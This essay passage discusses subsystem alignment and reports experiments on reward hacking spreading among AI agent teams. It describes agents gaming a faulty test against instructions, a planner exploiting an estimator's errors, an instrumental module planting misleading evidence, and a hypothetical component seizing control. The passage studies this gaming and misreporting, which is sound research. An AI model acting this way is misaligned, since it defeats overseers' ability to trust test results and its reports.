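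Conflicting goals can also appear without anyone choosing them. Developers often use a search, such as training, to find a program they couldn't write themselves, and that program may itself be an optimiser with its own objective. Demski and Garrabrant call such a program a mesa-optimizer. If training rewards making pizza, the result might be a system that values kneading dough. The two objectives produce similar behaviour during training but may lead to different behaviour under new conditions. Retraining a module is another search, so an upgrade could change the module's objective even if both versions get the same score.

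Demski and Garrabrant's *Subsystem Alignment* (2018), an earlier version of this discussion, drew several replies. Rohin Shah pointed out that subgoals can have limits. When he writes a post, he tries to make it good without considering his overall goals at every word, but he doesn't try to perfect it forever or use extreme methods. A part could likewise be given limited time, a restricted set of actions, or permission to use only normal strategies. The commenter nostalgebraist, who builds machine-learning models professionally, argued that a narrow output channel may be enough. One of his models can only choose which items from a set to show a user, so not much could go wrong even if a superhuman AI replaced it. David Manheim answered that the underlying problem exists whether a part is clever or stupid, because nobody can give it the full objective.

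Nostalgebraist's reply is persuasive for modules such as the price estimator, which returns one number. It is less persuasive for a planner that writes code, sends messages and spends money, because an interface narrow enough to remove the danger would also make the planner much less useful.

### When one module outgrows another

Upgrading one module at a time changes the balance of ability between modules at every step. Demski and Garrabrant call a design robust to relative scale if it does not depend on its parts being similarly capable. Some ordinary machine-learning methods lack this robustness. In a generative adversarial network, for example, one neural network imitates real data and another tries to detect the imitations. If one becomes much better than the other, training can fail because the networks stop learning from the contest.

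Their main example is an agent with two parts. The epistemic part is meant to form accurate beliefs about the world. The instrumental part chooses actions and uses those beliefs to judge how well it is doing. While the parts are evenly matched, the instrumental part can get a good report only by producing good results. If developers improve only the instrumental part, it may become able to predict what evidence the epistemic part will accept. It can then arrange for misleading evidence, so that the epistemic part reports success although nothing in the world has improved. This can happen even though the epistemic part is unchanged, because its reports were reliable only when the instrumental part was less capable.

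Suppose the purchasing assistant's old planner queries the estimator using the plain names on the shopping list. For "desk lamp", the estimator returns 40, and the shop charges 42. A stronger planner tries many descriptions of the same lamp and finds that "clearance desk lamp" returns an estimate of 25. It buys three for an estimated 75, well within its allowance of 95, but the shops charge 126. The planner bought the item it had queried and kept to its contract. The estimator had always been wrong about that description, but the old planner never used it. Checking the new planner alone would not reveal the fault, and neither would reviewing the estimator's record of accurate prices.

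The overspending would not have happened if the estimator had met its contract for every possible description. Relative scale therefore matters less when developers have proved that a module meets its contract, or enforce the contract with a guard, than when they have only tested the module with its old, weaker partners. In that case, developers who upgrade one module have reason to retest its unchanged neighbours, preferably against a program that deliberately searches for their errors.

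As another remedy, Shah suggested letting the epistemic part see the agent's actions, which would make it much easier to distinguish an agent that is arranging false evidence from one that is doing its job. In the assistant's case, the estimator could receive the planner's whole series of queries and reject repeated requests about the same lamp. This helps only if the estimator can recognise what the planner is doing, so it may stop working after a further upgrade.

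Improving the epistemic part can also cause trouble. Manheim's example is a self-driving car that is uncertain how badly a collision at 35 miles per hour injures pedestrians and should not run experiments to find out. Garrabrant described a more extreme case in which a very capable epistemic part tricks the rest of the system into giving it more control, then makes the world more predictable by destroying whatever is surprising. He considered this unrealistic and thought such a system much more likely to fail in some random direction. Demski and Garrabrant likewise say it is not very realistic to treat the two parts as separate agents with goals. Garrabrant's example is best read as a warning about designs that work only while their parts are evenly matched.

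A general theory would let us predict when such conflicts arise, but Jan Kulveit argues in *Hierarchical Agency* that nobody has a good mathematical account of agents composed of other agents. He wants one in which the parts and the whole are the same type of object, both can have goals and beliefs, and the levels can conflict. Contracts meet the first condition, since composing two contracts produces another contract. But they describe permitted behaviour rather than goals, so they can't represent a whole gaining power at the expense of its parts.

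### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

Experiments with teams of AI agents provide direct evidence about whether good behaviour by individuals carries over to a group. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests. An agent could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected, or act honestly by submitting correct code or reporting the faulty test.

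When agents built on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put them in teams that shared a record of each member's code, which was labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. The model's parameters and the rule against cheating were the same throughout.

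In the first round, when the record was empty and they had no example to copy, 33 percent of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling them that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Thirty of 68 agents working alone cheated when given the same sentence, while only 4 of 68 team members cheated without it.

Other models also copied accepted cheats, though to different degrees:

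| Model | No accepted cheats in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44 percent cheated | 96 percent | 100 percent |
| gpt-4.1 | 9 percent | 86 percent | 94 percent |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17 percent | 58 percent | 68 percent |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Cheating therefore doesn't always spread, but this result doesn't establish that one company's models are generally safer. Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and notes that Hu and colleagues found the reverse, with Claude Opus 4.7 copying teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

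Vaid also tested larger groups, using 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours, without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Overall, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Copying may not explain all of that gap, because agents facing the same tempting problem may cheat independently. The experiments in which agents saw identical code and only its label changed are better evidence of cause and effect.

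Those experiments suggest that agents treat acceptance as permission. In one, 96 percent of agents copied a cheat labelled as accepted, but only 68 percent did when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance. The share may have stayed that high because the record also showed agents how to pass an otherwise impossible test. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat. The reviewer controlled which submissions were approved, but not what agents saw in the shared record.

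The 7 percent rate was measured correctly, but only for agents working alone. In contract terms, it supported a guarantee that assumed no agent could see another's cheating, and the other agents could violate that assumption. Circular reasoning would be sound if every agent were certain to be honest whenever all earlier work was honest. But if each of 16 agents independently has a 4 percent chance of cheating after seeing only honest work, there is about a 48 percent chance that at least one will cheat in a given round. Once the record shows that the cheating was accepted, the 4 percent figure no longer applies to the other agents. Upgrading one agent could therefore change how all the others behave, even if the new version cheats only slightly more often than the old one.

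Vaid recommends testing models in conditions where they can see other agents' graded work. But the experiments cover only one kind of opportunity to cheat. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Within one conversation, seeing an accepted cheat raised the rate of cheating on a new problem from 32 to 70 percent. The effect largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes; the rate was then 39 percent. On a second problem in the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

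Some evidence of similar behaviour comes from outside controlled experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an incident in which exploits seem to have spread through a swarm of agents via a message board. The foundation cautions that it is unclear how strong this spread was. The agents probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been unusually receptive.

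Honest agents can limit cheating if they warn their teammates before a cheat is accepted. When the record contained an unlabelled cheat and a teammate warned the group about the faulty test, 20 percent of agents cheated. That rose to 82 percent when the record labelled the cheat as accepted, despite the same warning. Vaid therefore suggests accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the team before acceptance. Deleting rejected cheats from the shared record might also help, but nobody has yet tested whether that stops the spread.
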